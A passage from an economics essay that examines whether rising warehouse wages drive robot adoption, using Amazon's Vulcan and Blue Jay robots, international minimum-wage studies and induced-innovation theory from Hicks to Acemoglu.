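When Vulcan can't pick an item, the station releases the pod and a mobile robot takes it to a manual station, where a person picks the item. Park and colleagues warn that these extra trips could cause congestion on the warehouse floor.

As a rough calculation, suppose a person costs $24 an hour and picks 240 items an hour, close to the human stowing rate above. Each manual pick then costs 10 cents. Hudson and colleagues found that swapping one pod for another takes about six seconds. If the person has to wait that long for the extra pod, the wait adds 4 cents, so each item the robot fails to pick costs 14 cents in labour, plus the cost of the robot. A worker with a queue of pods would lose less time, but the figure leaves out congestion and the second journey.

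If the robot completes a share *s* of its requests, a manual pick costs *c* and a handover adds *k*, then sending requests to the robot first saves money only when the robot's own cost per request is below

$$s\,c - (1-s)\,k$$

At Vulcan's 71.5%, that is 6.0 cents. The next table gives the limit for other completion rates and levels of pay, with *c* and *k* both rising in line with labour cost:

| Share of requests completed | Labour at $19.20 an hour | Labour at $24 | Labour at $32 |
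|---|---|---|---|
| 71.5% | 4.8 cents | 6.0 cents | 8.0 cents |
| 90% | 6.9 cents | 8.6 cents | 11.5 cents |
| 97% | 7.7 cents | 9.6 cents | 12.8 cents |

For a warehouse that pays $24 an hour, raising the robot's completion rate from 71.5% to 90% would strengthen the case for automation as much as raising labour cost to about $34 would. A warehouse that pays $19.20 has a stronger reason to automate with a 90% robot than one that pays $24 has with the robot from the trial. Speed also matters, because a station that cost $15 an hour to own and run would have to process 250 requests an hour to stay within the limit of 6.0 cents per request. That is many times what Vulcan averaged in its trial. Realistic differences in pay would not have made Vulcan worth buying, which is what the readiness view predicts for an early robot.

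### A million robots, a few thousand arms

Scott Dresser, Amazon's vice president in charge of robotics, said in an interview published on 12 October 2026 that the company had more than a million robots. Most of them move things around. 虎嗅网 reported from the same interview that arms able to handle products or parcels numbered only in the thousands, so they make up less than about 1% of the total. Amazon expected to more than double the number of arms during 2026 and to use its Vulcan robot more widely in 2027.

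The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because an arm may save far more labour than a mobile robot. A single arm could do much of a picker's job, while a warehouse needs many mobile robots to keep one picker supplied. Even so, a few thousand arms is a small number for a company that stows items by hand more than 14 billion times a year, according to Hudson and colleagues.

Amazon has also dropped a robot soon after announcing it. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay in October 2025 as a system that coordinates several robotic arms. Amazon confirmed in a note added to that page on 25 February 2026 that it no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations, though it still uses the underlying technology. Sen (2026), in *Amazon Abandons Blue Jay Warehouse Robot In Less Than Six Months*, relayed a Business Insider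 report that work had stopped in January because of high costs, complicated manufacturing and problems deploying the system.

Blue Jay is mixed evidence for the readiness view. Its implementation problems suggest that the machine was not ready, but its high cost is also a question of wages, because a robot that costs too much at one wage could be worth having at a higher one. We cannot tell whether any realistic wage would have made Blue Jay worth using without knowing how far it was from paying for itself.

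### Robots spread while real pay was low

A second argument against rising wages as the driver of automation is that goods-to-person robots began to spread after real warehouse pay had fallen. When Amazon began filling its buildings with Kiva robots after 2012, average US warehouse pay, adjusted for inflation, was below its 2001 level. Average warehouse pay rose 41% over the decade to June 2026, but most of that rise only kept up with prices, since the official consumer price index had already risen about 35% between June 2016 and September 2025. Real pay therefore grew by less than 5% over the decade, while Amazon's fleet grew to more than a million robots.

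The size of the savings helps explain this. At a busy site, a large goods-to-person system like the $5 million one in the earlier example pays off even if wages are somewhat lower. A machine that at least doubles what each picker can do, as Kiva's apparently did, is worth buying over a wide range of wages.

This argument shows that robots can spread without a rise in real pay, but few people claim otherwise. Buyers weigh pay against the cost of the machine, so falling wages can delay automation without preventing it. In the earlier example, a warehouse with a steady labour cost of $24 an hour bought its robot after about 2.8 years. If its pay instead fell by 0.5% a year, it would buy after about 3.0 years, a couple of months later.

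Amazon was also largely responsible for the spread of Kiva's robots. Its online orders were growing very fast, it needed to get more goods out of each building, and it owned the robot maker. A company in that position might have automated at almost any wage, so its history is weak evidence about a warehouse with steady orders that has to buy robots from someone else.

### Readiness is part of the cost rule

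Economists who think pay matters reply that the rule for when to buy a robot already accounts for speed and reliability, because these determine how many hours of work the robot replaces. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which estimates how much of each country's work machines could do, counts a task as exposed to automation only if current technology can do a meaningful part of it "at sufficient quality, reliability, and effective cost".

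The reply also exposes a weakness in the comparison between Kiva and Vulcan. Pay was the same for both tasks, so the comparison shows that readiness matters but can't rule out an effect of pay. Nobody knows whether Amazon would have had a working picking arm in 2020 if it had paid its pickers twice as much.

How long the lowest-paying warehouses wait to buy robots after the highest-paying ones do depends on how fast robots improve, which remains in dispute. Suppose full labour costs at the highest-paying warehouses are double those at the lowest-paying ones. The lowest-paying warehouses then buy about two years later if a robot's break-even cost falls by 35% a year, and almost nine years later if it falls by 8%.

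The results from stowing roughly indicate which is closer. The best contest robot managed about 100 items an hour in 2016, and Vulcan managed 224 in 2025, an improvement of about 9% a year. At that rate, a warehouse with a labour cost of $19.20 would buy about two and a half years after one with a cost of $24. But the range of items robots could handle also grew. The contest robot handled a short list of products on a test rig, whereas Barchart, a financial news site, reported that Vulcan could handle 75% of the million different items at Amazon's warehouse in Spokane, Washington. Overall progress was therefore probably faster than 9% a year and the delay shorter, though a better robot may also cost more, which would lengthen the delay.

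### A task can be feasible and still not worth automating

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of building a computer vision system for each task and compared it with the wages the system would save. Only 23% of the wages that US firms paid for work computer vision could do went to tasks that would have been worth automating at the costs of the time.

"Beyond AI Exposure" gives the example of a small bakery that might use a camera to check its ingredients for spoilage. Checking takes about 6% of a baker's time, so with five bakers earning $48,000 each, the system could save about $14,000 a year. That is much less than it would cost to build and run, so although the camera would work, the bakery has too little checking to justify it.

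The 23% figure is now out of date, because general-purpose vision models have become much better and cheaper to adapt. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) revisits the question for more than 420 tasks and examines when it pays to automate only part of a task. It measures a task's difficulty by how many separate visual judgements the task needs and how many categories the system must tell apart. It credits a system only with the share of working time that depends on vision. Both studies cover vision but not grasping. A warehouse arm needs both vision and expensive hardware, and cheaper software does not replace the hardware.

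Warehouses face a version of the bakery's problem. If developing a stowing robot cost $100 million, Amazon would pay less than a cent per item when spreading that over the 14 billion items it stows in a year. A company that stows 10 million items a year would pay $10 per item. Most operators have to wait until a supplier has enough customers to share the cost, even when the technology is ready.

Partial automation also lowers the standard that a robot has to meet. Aaron Parness, who led the development of Vulcan, told an interviewer, "I don't believe in 100% automation." Amazon gives Vulcan the highest and lowest bins, which people reach by climbing a ladder or crouching, and leaves the middle of the pod and the awkward items to workers. Hudson and colleagues estimated that if robots filled only the top rows, human stowers would work 4.5% faster. Readiness therefore depends on which part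 of a job a robot can do. A firm can start buying robots before they could replace any worker, and higher pay makes it worthwhile to automate a smaller part of the job.

### Who decides which robots get better

Labour costs influence which problems companies pay engineers to work on, whereas the readiness view treats technical progress as coming from outside the warehouse industry. At 243 stows an hour, Amazon's 14 billion manual stows a year would take nearly 58 million hours, costing about $1.4 billion at $24 an hour. That gives Amazon good reason to spend years on a stowing robot. If its workers cost half as much, the potential saving would be half as large. Amazon also paid for the contests that drew university researchers to the problem.

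Amazon also had motives other than pay. It says Vulcan began as a way to save workers from climbing ladders, which is slow and can cause injuries. The lost time and the injuries are both labour costs in the broad sense, but a rise in wages would directly affect only the cost of the lost time. The studies of patents address whether higher wages measurably steer research.

Many of the advances that made Vulcan possible came from general computer vision research, which had little to do with warehouse wages. Park and colleagues adapted separate general models for outlining objects in pictures, judging depth from a single photograph, and following objects in video. The tracking, together with the robot's ability to change its plan mid-pick, raised the success rate from 86% to 91%. Labour costs probably influenced Amazon's decision to build a picking robot, but they had much less influence on when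 it became possible. Technical readiness is therefore partly a slow effect of pay across the whole market and partly independent of pay.

### What recent robot learning changes

Much of Vulcan's picking software consisted of rules that engineers wrote by hand. They fixed the most common kind of failure, then moved on to the next. Park and colleagues expected this approach to become less efficient, because the remaining failures were rarer and each needed its own solution. If nothing offset this, progress would slow just as robots came close to being worth buying, and wages would matter more to the pace of automation.

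Learning from data may prevent the slowdown. Park and colleagues trained a system in simulation to turn camera images directly into movements, and on real robots it succeeded about as often as the handwritten rules. It also recovered from some difficult situations, such as picking an item from the bottom of a stack. A model that learned which attempts were likely to succeed raised the stowing robot's rate by about 7%. Dresser said in October 2026 that Sparrow was using foundation models, large models trained on broad data, to handle the variety of products.

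These gains are useful, but most have been gradual so far. Engineers also find it harder to see why a learned system failed, and have to retrain it without losing what it could already do. Training also can't overcome some physical obstacles, such as a surface too narrow for a suction cup to grip, so Amazon has been testing a thin blade with suction along its side, which could slide between items.

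Faster learning would shorten the delay that low pay causes. It also makes early use more valuable, because the data come from robots in use. Robin's model learned from picks in real warehouses, and the stowing model needs new data whenever engineers change the robot's behaviour. This partly supports Avent's argument that technology improves where firms use it. If high pay leads a few large firms to install picking arms early, their data could improve the arms, though other warehouses would benefit only if those firms or their suppliers sell the improved machines.

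## Whether firms adopt more machines when pay is pushed up

Firms that own robots tend to pay well, but this is weak evidence that high pay led them to buy robots, because large, productive firms can afford both. *The Impact of Minimum Wage Shock on Robot Adaption in Turkey* (Akgunduz, Aytun and Cilasun, 2024) found that only 4.8% of workers at robot-importing firms earned about the minimum wage, compared with more than 40% of employees overall. This was mainly because robot importers were mostly big companies. A simple comparison of firms would suggest that high pay strongly promotes automation, even if the pattern arose only because big companies pay more and buy more equipment of every kind.

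Growth in warehousing causes a similar problem, because a boom could raise both pay and robot purchases even if neither affected the other. *Pandemic-Related Trends in Warehouse Technology Adoption*, a report from the UC Berkeley Labor Center, describes how the boom in online shopping increased demand for warehouse workers, put upward pressure on wages and increased interest in automation.

Economists therefore look for changes in pay that individual firms did not choose. Most of them study increases in the minimum wage.

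### Minimum wages and state borders

The usual way to estimate this effect is called difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of factories with robots rises from 1.0% to 1.5% in a state that raises its minimum wage, and from 0.9% to 1.2% in a state that doesn't. The shares rose by 0.5 and 0.3 percentage points, so the estimated effect of the law is 0.2 points. That estimate is right only if the two states would have followed the same trend without the law. Researchers usually check whether the states' trends matched in the years before the law.

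States don't raise their minimum wages at random, as Dai and Qiu (2024) point out in *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption*. A booming economy might make a state more likely to raise its minimum wage and its firms more likely to buy machines. Many studies therefore compare only neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, where firms share much of their local economy but face different wage laws.

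Border comparisons have weaknesses too. Firms on the lower-wage side may raise pay to compete for workers, which hides part of the effect. If factories that rely on manual work close on the higher-wage side, the share of remaining factories with robots rises even if no factory buys a robot.

### Robots in American factories

The most direct American evidence is *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots*, a Census Bureau working paper that found an 8% rise in robot adoption when the minimum wage was 10% higher. Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026) linked confidential census records to customs records from 1992 to 2021. They covered about 240,000 single-site manufacturers, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*. They counted a firm as an adopter once it began importing robots from Japan, Germany or Switzerland.

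In its preferred test, one study compared firms in counties on either side of a state border. Adoption of machines rose by 8.4% for a 10% increase in the minimum wage. A state-level analysis gave almost the same figure, and the result held after controlling for firm size, age, industry and right-to-work laws, which limit unions' power to collect fees from workers. Broad differences between states are therefore unlikely to explain the effect.

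The measure of adoption misses firms that bought an American-made robot or bought an imported one through a local dealer. This affects the estimate only if higher minimum wages change how firms buy robots as well as whether they buy them. The sample also leaves out companies with several sites, including nearly all the big operators that own most warehouse robots.

The effect is also surprisingly large for a change in the minimum wage, since most factory workers earn more than the minimum. Suppose the law affected pay at only a fifth of the factories, and those factories normally bought robots at the average rate. If the other factories did not respond, adoption at the affected ones would have to rise by 42% to produce an overall increase of 8.4%. A rise that large is possible, because employers often also raise pay for workers slightly above the minimum, but its size is a reason for some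 caution about the exact 8.4% figure.

### Converting the result to percentage points

The 8.4% is relative to the average adoption rate, which published summaries of the paper do not give. The number of extra adopters depends on that rate:

| Average chance that a firm adopts robots | Chance after a 10% higher minimum wage | Extra adopters per 10,000 firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.217% | 1.7 |
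| 1% | 1.084% | 8.4 |
| 3% | 3.252% | 25.2 |

Robots are rare in most countries, so the true figure is probably in the lower part of this range. Only 1.55% of German plants used robots in 2018 (Deng, Pluempe and Stegmaier, 2020, *Robot Adoption at German Plants*). In Turkey, 716 of 465,587 manufacturers (about 0.15%) had ever imported one. The minimum wage can therefore have a clear effect on adoption and still leave almost every factory without a robot.

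The paper also did not measure what happened to workers afterwards. Robert Seamans, a co-author, told NYU Stern in *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* that the research does not imply that minimum wages are "inherently harmful".

### Turkey's sudden increase

Turkey raised its minimum wage by 33.5% in 2016. Akgunduz and colleagues compared manufacturers that had employed many minimum-wage workers in 2015 with those that had employed few. The increase should have cost the first group much more, so if pay drives automation, those firms should have started importing more robots.

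Across all firms, the study found no significant effect of higher labour costs on robot adoption. Most Turkish manufacturers are small and had never imported a robot, so even a large increase in labour costs left them far from buying one. Medium-sized firms (50 to 249 workers) did respond, and large firms responded more strongly. About 13% of large firms had imported robots, compared with about 0.1% of all other firms.

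The size of the response is unclear. According to the paper's abstract, each additional percentage point of minimum-wage staff raised the probability of importing robots by 0.4% for medium firms and 2.7% for large ones, but the main text gives 2% for large firms. These figures can hardly be percentage points, because a large firm with ten more points of minimum-wage staff would then be at least 20 points more likely to import robots, which is more than the share of large firms that had ever done so.

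Large firms became steadily more likely to import robots after 2016, and those that already had robots kept adding more. A study that stopped after a year would have missed much of this. The response was also stronger in more competitive industries, where firms would find it harder to pass the cost of higher pay on to customers.

The Turkish result suggests that raising the minimum wage may do little to promote automation. The firms whose labour costs rise most are often small ones that are unlikely to buy robots at any realistic wage, while the likely buyers already pay more than the minimum. American warehousing may be similarly split between small, low-paying operators and large companies that pay better and use more machines.

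### China before and after 2008

Minimum wages in China vary by city. *Labor Costs and the Adoption of Robots in China*, by Fan, Hu and Tang, uses this variation to compare neighbouring cities on opposite sides of provincial borders. From 2004 to 2007, the minimum wage had a negligible effect on robot imports. From 2008 to 2012, a 10% increase raised a firm's probability of adopting robots by 0.11 percentage points, compared with an average probability of 0.19%.

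The rise of 0.11 percentage points is a relative rise of 58%, about seven times the American figure of 8.4%. The absolute rises might be similar, because if 1.3% of the American firms adopted robots on average, an 8.4% rise would also be 0.11 percentage points.

The change between the two periods fits the break-even rule. If robots cost far more than Chinese workers before 2008, a modest rise in pay would not have led firms to buy them. As wages rose and robots improved, a further rise could have made robots worth buying for more firms. This would also partly support the readiness view, because pay would have mattered only once the machines were good and cheap enough. But other things changed around 2008, including the global financial crisis, so the comparison can't prove this explanation.

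Freeman, Liu and colleagues, in *Minimum Wages and the Rise of Firms' Robot Adoption in China*, also found that higher minimum wages increased robot adoption between 2001 and 2012. They found larger effects in labour-intensive industries and those with a lot of routine work, which resemble warehousing, whereas Fan and colleagues found larger effects in industries that rely on skilled labour, which are unlike warehousing.

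### Germany's first national minimum wage

Germany introduced a national minimum wage of €8.50 an hour in January 2015. The published version of *Robot Adoption at German Plants* found that manufacturing plants that raised wages because of the law were more likely to adopt robots, but called this evidence "suggestive". Plants that had to raise pay differed from other plants in many ways, and plant size predicted robot adoption more reliably than anything else the researchers examined.

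Liang (2024), in *Firms' Risk Adjustments to Minimum Wage*, compared German firms by the share of their workers who had earned less than €8.50 an hour before the minimum wage law. The more affected firms did not replace a significant amount of labour with capital, which includes more than machines. Their total labour costs rose and their profits fell.

Liang estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.31, meaning that when labour becomes 10% more expensive relative to capital, firms use about 3.1% more capital per unit of labour. Capital here includes buildings, vehicles and all other equipment. Liang also cites a study by Bossler and colleagues that found no change in investment at German workplaces affected by the minimum wage. Its data ended in 2015, the law's first year, when many firms would have had little time to choose and install a machine.

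The robot and investment results do not necessarily conflict. If the law had raised the share of plants with robots by 8%, from 1.55% to about 1.67%, only about one plant in 800 would have adopted robots. A study of total investment could easily miss a change that small.

### Spending on machinery and computers

Chen (2019), in *What Do Establishments Do When Wages Increase?*, studied how actual wages affected American factories over 23 years. The effect of actual wages is more useful for warehouses than the effect of the legal minimum. Chen used only the part of each wage change that minimum-wage laws could explain, a technique called instrumental variables. A 1% rise in production workers' hourly pay reduced their total hours by 0.7% and increased spending on machinery and equipment by 2.7%.

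This estimate is much larger than Liang's, but it measures the change in a firm's yearly spending on machines, while Liang's measures the change in the stock of machines the firm owns. Suppose a factory normally spends a tenth of the value of its machines on new ones each year. A 10% pay rise would increase that spending by 27%, which would add only 2.7% to the stock in the first year.

Evidence from outside manufacturing comes mostly from shops, hotels and restaurants. Dai and Qiu studied 13 increases in state minimum wages of at least $0.25 an hour. They matched workplaces in the affected states with workplaces just across the border, in states that did not change their minimum wage for eight years around the increase. In the first three years after an increase, affected workplaces raised their information technology (IT) budgets by between $10,328 and $66,808 a year. In the preferred estimate,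 IT spending as a share of revenue rose by 0.512 percentage points from an average of 2.289%, a 22.4% increase.

The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and the researchers found no significant effect of the increases on workplaces across the border. With the extra spending, the typical workplace bought about two more computers. The number of computers per employee rose by 8.6%, partly because employment was 2.7% lower than it would otherwise have been.

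The study is about computers rather than robots, but adopting computers may be a common first step in warehouse automation. Gutelius and Theodore found that a third of warehouses lacked the software that many machines need. Dai and Qiu found the biggest responses at workplaces that had few computers or low revenue per worker. If warehouses behave similarly, higher pay might first lead the least automated ones to buy software, which would not appear in a count of robots but would make robots easier to add later.

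Companies with 50 to 499 employees also changed their budgets much more than smaller or larger ones. In Turkey, by contrast, the largest firms responded most. A plausible reason for the difference is that medium-sized companies can afford new computers but not industrial robots, while the largest retailers already had the computers they needed.

### What happened to jobs that machines can do

Economists once largely assumed that the lowest-paid jobs would be too costly to automate, according to Phelan and Aaronson (2020). Some later research tested this by looking at which workers lose jobs after a minimum-wage rise. This evidence is indirect because it covers employment rather than firms' purchases of machines.

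The economists Grace Lordan and David Neumark used data from 1980 to 2015 to see whether minimum wages affected "automatable" jobs, those made up mainly of routine tasks. Their main estimate, reported by Hughes in *Robots Gain from Higher Minimum Wage*, is that a $1 increase in the minimum wage lowered the automatable share of low-skilled workers' jobs by 0.43 percentage points. The average minimum wage over the period was $6.77, according to Axios' *Study*, so $1 was a rise of about 15%.

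Michael Reich, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that two earlier studies had found no significant net effect on employment in automatable jobs. He also criticised the paper for leaving out workers with any college education and for not checking whether growth in other low-paid jobs offset the loss. Neumark replied that he had focused on people without college education because minimum-wage laws are meant for them.

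Reich's last objection matters more for judging whether workers were worse off than for judging the pace of automation, because a firm that replaces cashiers with machines and hires more cleaners has still automated. A bigger weakness for studying automation is that routine jobs can disappear without any new machine, such as when a factory closes or moves assembly work to another country.

### Why higher pay can also reduce investment

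Some studies find that firms invest less when the minimum wage rises. *Higher Minimum Wages Reduce Capital Expenditures*, by Gustafson and Kotter, compared publicly traded companies in states where the federal minimum wage applied with companies in states that already had a higher minimum. Retail, restaurant and entertainment companies in the first group cut capital spending when the federal minimum rose, mostly one to two years after the law took effect. Investment in other industries changed little.

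An earlier version, Gustafson and Kotter's *Minimum Wage and Corporate Policies* (2018), found that affected firms also made fewer acquisitions and added assets and sites more slowly. As an example, Gustafson told Pennsylvania Business Report, for *Penn State Report*, that if ten people were thinking of opening a second store, one or two would cancel or delay it after a minimum-wage rise.

Dai and Qiu found more IT spending in two of the same industries. Both results can be right, because a retailer that installs self-service checkouts but cancels a new store spends more on automation and less on capital overall. The two studies also covered different companies. Dai and Qiu's effect came mostly from companies with fewer than 500 workers, while publicly traded retailers are usually much larger.

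Economists have a standard formula for these opposing effects. In a competitive market, if a firm's costs rise in proportion to its output and it passes them on to customers, then

$$\%\Delta K = s\,(\sigma - \eta)\,\%\Delta w$$

where *K* is the firm's capital, *w* is the wage, *s* is labour's share of costs, *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, and *η* is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The firm uses more capital per unit of output because labour costs more, but it sells less because its prices rise. Capital increases overall only if *σ* is larger than *η*.

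If labour makes up 60% of costs and wages rise by 10%, the formula gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution (*σ*) | Sales response to price (*η*) | Change in capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.1 | +1.3% |
| 0.31 | 1 | −4.1% |
| 1.5 | 1 | +3.0% |
| 1.5 | 2 | −3.0% |

For warehouses, *η* depends on how widely pay rises. Storage and handling are a small part of the price of most goods, so if pay rose everywhere, shoppers would buy only slightly less and *η* would be low. If only one state raised its minimum wage, companies could store their goods in a neighboring state, and *η* for warehouses in the first state could be high. A national pay rise is therefore more likely to lead to automation, while a local one may lead some operators to move.

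The formula leaves out cash. Liang found that affected firms in Germany borrowed less and held more cash after their profits fell. Such a firm may reject a machine that would save money, because a loan would add to its risks when its profits are already down.

Higher pay can also discourage automation when machines and low-paid workers complement each other. Chu, Cozzi and Fan built a model in which a higher minimum wage increases automation if firms can't easily replace low-skilled workers with high-skilled ones, and reduces it if they can. A warehouse can't easily replace pickers with engineers, so in this model a higher minimum wage would increase automation there.

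### When workers become scarce

Labour can also become expensive because workers are harder to find. The Bracero programme brought Mexican farm workers to the United States on seasonal contracts until the government ended it in 1964. Dai and Qiu cite Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), who found that farmers responded by adopting new production technologies where they could. Tomato growers in California, for instance, switched to mechanical harvesters within a few years. Clemens and his co-authors also found that some farmers switched crops, and detected no effect on farm wages.

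The Bracero case is useful because the loss of workers was large and farmers did not choose it. When workers became scarce, tomato growers could mechanise quickly because engineers had already developed a suitable harvester and a tougher tomato. Wages may have stayed flat because growers bought machines instead of competing for the remaining workers. If so, a study that measured only pay would have missed the reason for the purchases.

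Dai and Qiu also cite Lewis (2011), who found that a larger share of low-skilled workers in a city's workforce led its factories to adopt less automation machinery.

Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Demographics and Automation* (2022), found that countries that were ageing faster adopted more industrial robots. They argued that ageing reduces the supply of middle-aged workers, who do much of the manual work in factories. This is weaker evidence of cause than a border comparison because countries differ in so many ways, but it covers decades, so it can capture slow responses that short studies miss. Warehouse work is also physically demanding, so a shortage of younger workers would probably affect it too.

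### How far this carries over to warehouses

No published study appears to isolate the effect of higher pay on robot purchases by warehouses. The closest evidence comes from factories, shops and farms, which all differ from warehouses.

A higher minimum wage would probably have less effect on most American warehouses than the factory studies suggest, because the typical picker already earns far more than the minimum.

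A 10% rise in what warehouses actually pay would matter much more. If warehouses responded as strongly as Chen's factories, they would spend 27% more on machinery. That figure is very rough, because it covers all kinds of factory equipment and comes from one study. The direction of the effect is more reliable, since studies in the United States, Turkey, China and Germany all found more robot adoption among at least some firms whose labour costs rose.

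The effect of higher pay also depends on the type of machine. Factory robots are mostly mature machines that repeat the same movement in a controlled space. Goods-to-person robots are similar, so the factory results probably apply to them fairly well. Picking arms are less mature, more like the robots that Chinese firms mostly ignored before 2008, so higher pay would have had little effect on purchases of them so far.

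Some warehouse machines are also easier than others to install in an existing building. A study of restaurants published by the Cato Institute found that chains both closed and opened more restaurants in the year after a minimum-wage rise. The researchers explained this with a model in which owners can choose how much machinery to use in a new restaurant but cannot change its methods after it opens. A warehouse with fixed conveyors and cranes is similarly hard to change. Mobile carts can work in ordinary aisles, so an operator can add them when pay rises without waiting for a new building.

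With fixed systems, firms respond to higher pay faster when the industry is growing rapidly, because more buildings are new. Suppose new sites make up 5% of all warehouses each year and existing sites never change. Two years after a pay rise, operators would have chosen machines at the new pay level for only about a tenth of warehouses. If new sites made up 2%, the share would be about 4%. An operator whose orders are rising fast is also less likely than Gustafson's store owners to cancel an expansion because of higher pay.

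Renting robots should make firms' response to higher pay larger and faster. Affected firms in Germany became more cautious about borrowing, and small firms in Turkey did not respond at all. Small warehouses that can rent robots might respond even though small factories could not.

High turnover could strengthen or weaken the effect of higher pay on automation. It makes automation easier because a warehouse that loses half its workers every year can cut its workforce without laying anyone off. But higher pay also persuades more people to stay, and the savings on replacing workers offset part of the raise. Suppose it costs $5,000 to replace a worker who works 2,000 hours a year. With 49% turnover, replacement adds about $1.23 to the cost of each hour. If a $1 raise cut turnover to 39%, the added cost would fall to about $0.98, and the full cost of an hour of labour would rise by only $0.75.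 The raise would then increase the incentive to automate by a quarter less than if turnover had stayed the same.

How firms respond to higher pay also depends on how many tasks are close to the point where a robot costs the same as a worker. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimated that robots could do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings, and rated warehouse jobs as highly exposed. But robots were cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. Anthropic expects that share to take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices keep falling at their past rate.

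Those figures imply that the share of tasks for which robots are competitive rises by about 9% a year, if it grows at a steady rate. By the earlier delay formula, a 10% rise in labour cost has the same effect as 1.2 to 4.8 years of progress, if robots' break-even cost falls by 2% to 8% a year. The rise in labour cost would therefore increase the share from 0.3% to roughly 0.33% to 0.46%, a relative increase of 11% to 52%, but robots would still be too expensive for nearly all work. Anthropic's 0.3% covers the whole economy, however, and the figure for warehouses is probably much higher, because goods-to-person robots already save money at many busy sites.

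## Whether higher wages lead to labour-saving inventions

When wages rise, a warehouse can only buy machines that already exist. Wages would matter far more if they also influenced what engineers invent, because a picking arm that worked well would change every warehouse's decision about whether to automate, including those whose own wages had not risen. The theory of induced innovation predicts that wages have this influence. Economists have argued about the theory since the 1930s, and since the late 2010s some have tested it by counting automation patents.

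### From Hicks to cost shares

The British economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of labour and capital is "itself a spur to invention", and that the inventions will economise on whichever has become more expensive. Acemoglu's *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010) quotes this passage and reviews the historical cases people have used to support it. H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that American industry mechanised faster than British industry in the 19th century because American workers were scarce and expensive. Robert Allen argued in 2008 that high wages in 18th-century Britain explain why the spinning jenny and the water frame appeared there, and why they spread much more slowly in France and India.

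These cases don't separate the effect of wages on invention from their effect on adoption. Spinning machines saved less money in France because French wages were lower, which would explain why they spread slowly there even if wages had nothing to do with their invention.

In 1960 the Australian economist W. E. G. Salter raised the more basic objection that firms want to cut total costs and don't care which input they save. Even if wages have doubled, a firm has no reason to prefer an invention that saves $10,000 a year in wages to one that saves $10,000 a year in equipment.

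Charles Kennedy answered in 1964. He accepted that firms care only about total cost, but supposed that they face a trade-off, since effort that goes into saving labour cannot also go into saving capital. He called the set of best available combinations the innovation possibility frontier. Let *a* be the yearly percentage fall in the labour needed per unit of output, and *b* the yearly percentage fall in the capital needed. If labour makes up a share *s* of costs and capital makes up the rest, the cost of a unit falls each year by

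$$s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

A 1% saving of labour cuts total cost by 0.6% if labour is 60% of costs, but by only 0.3% if labour is 30%. The firm looks for the point on the frontier, *b* = *f*(*a*), where the total fall is largest. Saving one more unit of labour gains it *s*, but costs it (1 − *s*) times the capital saving it gives up. At the best point the gain and the loss are equal, so

$$-f'(a) = \frac{s}{1-s}$$

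The left-hand side is the capital saving that the firm gives up for a little more labour saving. It grows as the firm seeks more labour saving, because the easy ideas run out. A firm with a larger labour share is willing to give up more capital saving, so it chooses inventions that save more labour.

For example, suppose a research team can save 5% a year on labour alone, 5% on capital alone, or any mixture for which *a*² + *b*² = 25. Its best choices are:

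| Labour's share of costs | Labour saving per year | Capital saving per year | Fall in total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 60% | 4.2% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 80% | 4.9% | 1.2% | 4.1% |

In Kennedy's theory, a higher wage affects invention only by changing labour's share of costs, and that change may be small. If labour is 60% of costs and wages rise by 10% while staff and equipment stay the same, labour's share rises to 62.3%. The best rate of labour saving in the example then rises from 4.16% to 4.28% a year. The response would be larger if the team could more easily switch between saving labour and saving capital.

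Higher wages could also give firms less reason to look for labour-saving inventions. A firm that can easily replace workers with existing machines might spend a smaller share of its costs on labour after a pay rise, so it would gain less from such inventions. This happens when the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is above 1. Liang's estimate for German firms is well below that, at 0.31, so higher wages probably encourage labour-saving inventions, as Hicks expected.

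### What the trade-off leaves out

The economist William Nordhaus objected in 1973 that Kennedy's frontier has no basis in how research works. Nobody in the theory pays for research or decides how much of it to do. The frontier also stays the same regardless of what people have already invented.

Warehouse automation shows why Kennedy's assumption is implausible. If it were right, the next 10% saving of labour after robots eliminated the walking should have been as easy to find as the last, but Amazon took another 13 years to get a picking robot through a pilot.

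Work on Kennedy's version of the theory largely stopped after this. Economists came back to the question decades later with models in which companies pay for research because they expect to profit from it.

### When scarce labour encourages invention

Daron Acemoglu of MIT asked when scarce labour leads to better technology, and found that it depends on what the technology does to workers' marginal product, the value that one more worker adds. In his main model, a single company develops a technology and sells it to producers in the form of machines. Let *G*(*L*, *θ*) be the part of the producers' output that depends on their workers *L* and on how advanced the technology *θ* is, and let *C*(*θ*) be the cost of developing it. The company's most profitable choice is the level that maximises

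$$G(L,\theta) - C(\theta)$$

The company keeps improving the technology until one more improvement would cost as much as it adds. If workers become scarcer, the company goes further only if the scarcity makes each improvement worth more. That is the case when

$$\frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial L\,\partial\theta} < 0$$

The same expression also measures how better technology changes the marginal product of labour. Scarce labour therefore encourages technology that lowers labour's marginal product and discourages technology that raises it. Acemoglu calls the first kind "strongly labor saving".

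Suppose a warehouse earns 30 cents an item on the first 1,000 items it picks in an hour and 20 cents on any beyond that, because the extra work comes from customers who pay less. Each picker handles 100 items an hour. If the warehouse has eight pickers, a ninth adds $30 an hour. If it also has an arm that picks 300 items an hour, the ninth picker adds only $20, because the arm and the other eight pickers already pick more than 1,000 items. If it has a scanner that makes every picker 10% faster instead of the arm, the ninth picker adds $33.

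The value of each invention changes as Acemoglu's result predicts when the warehouse has fewer workers:

| Invention | Value per hour with nine pickers | Value per hour with seven pickers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm that picks 300 items an hour | $70 | $90 |
| Scanner that makes pickers 10% faster | $27 | $21 |

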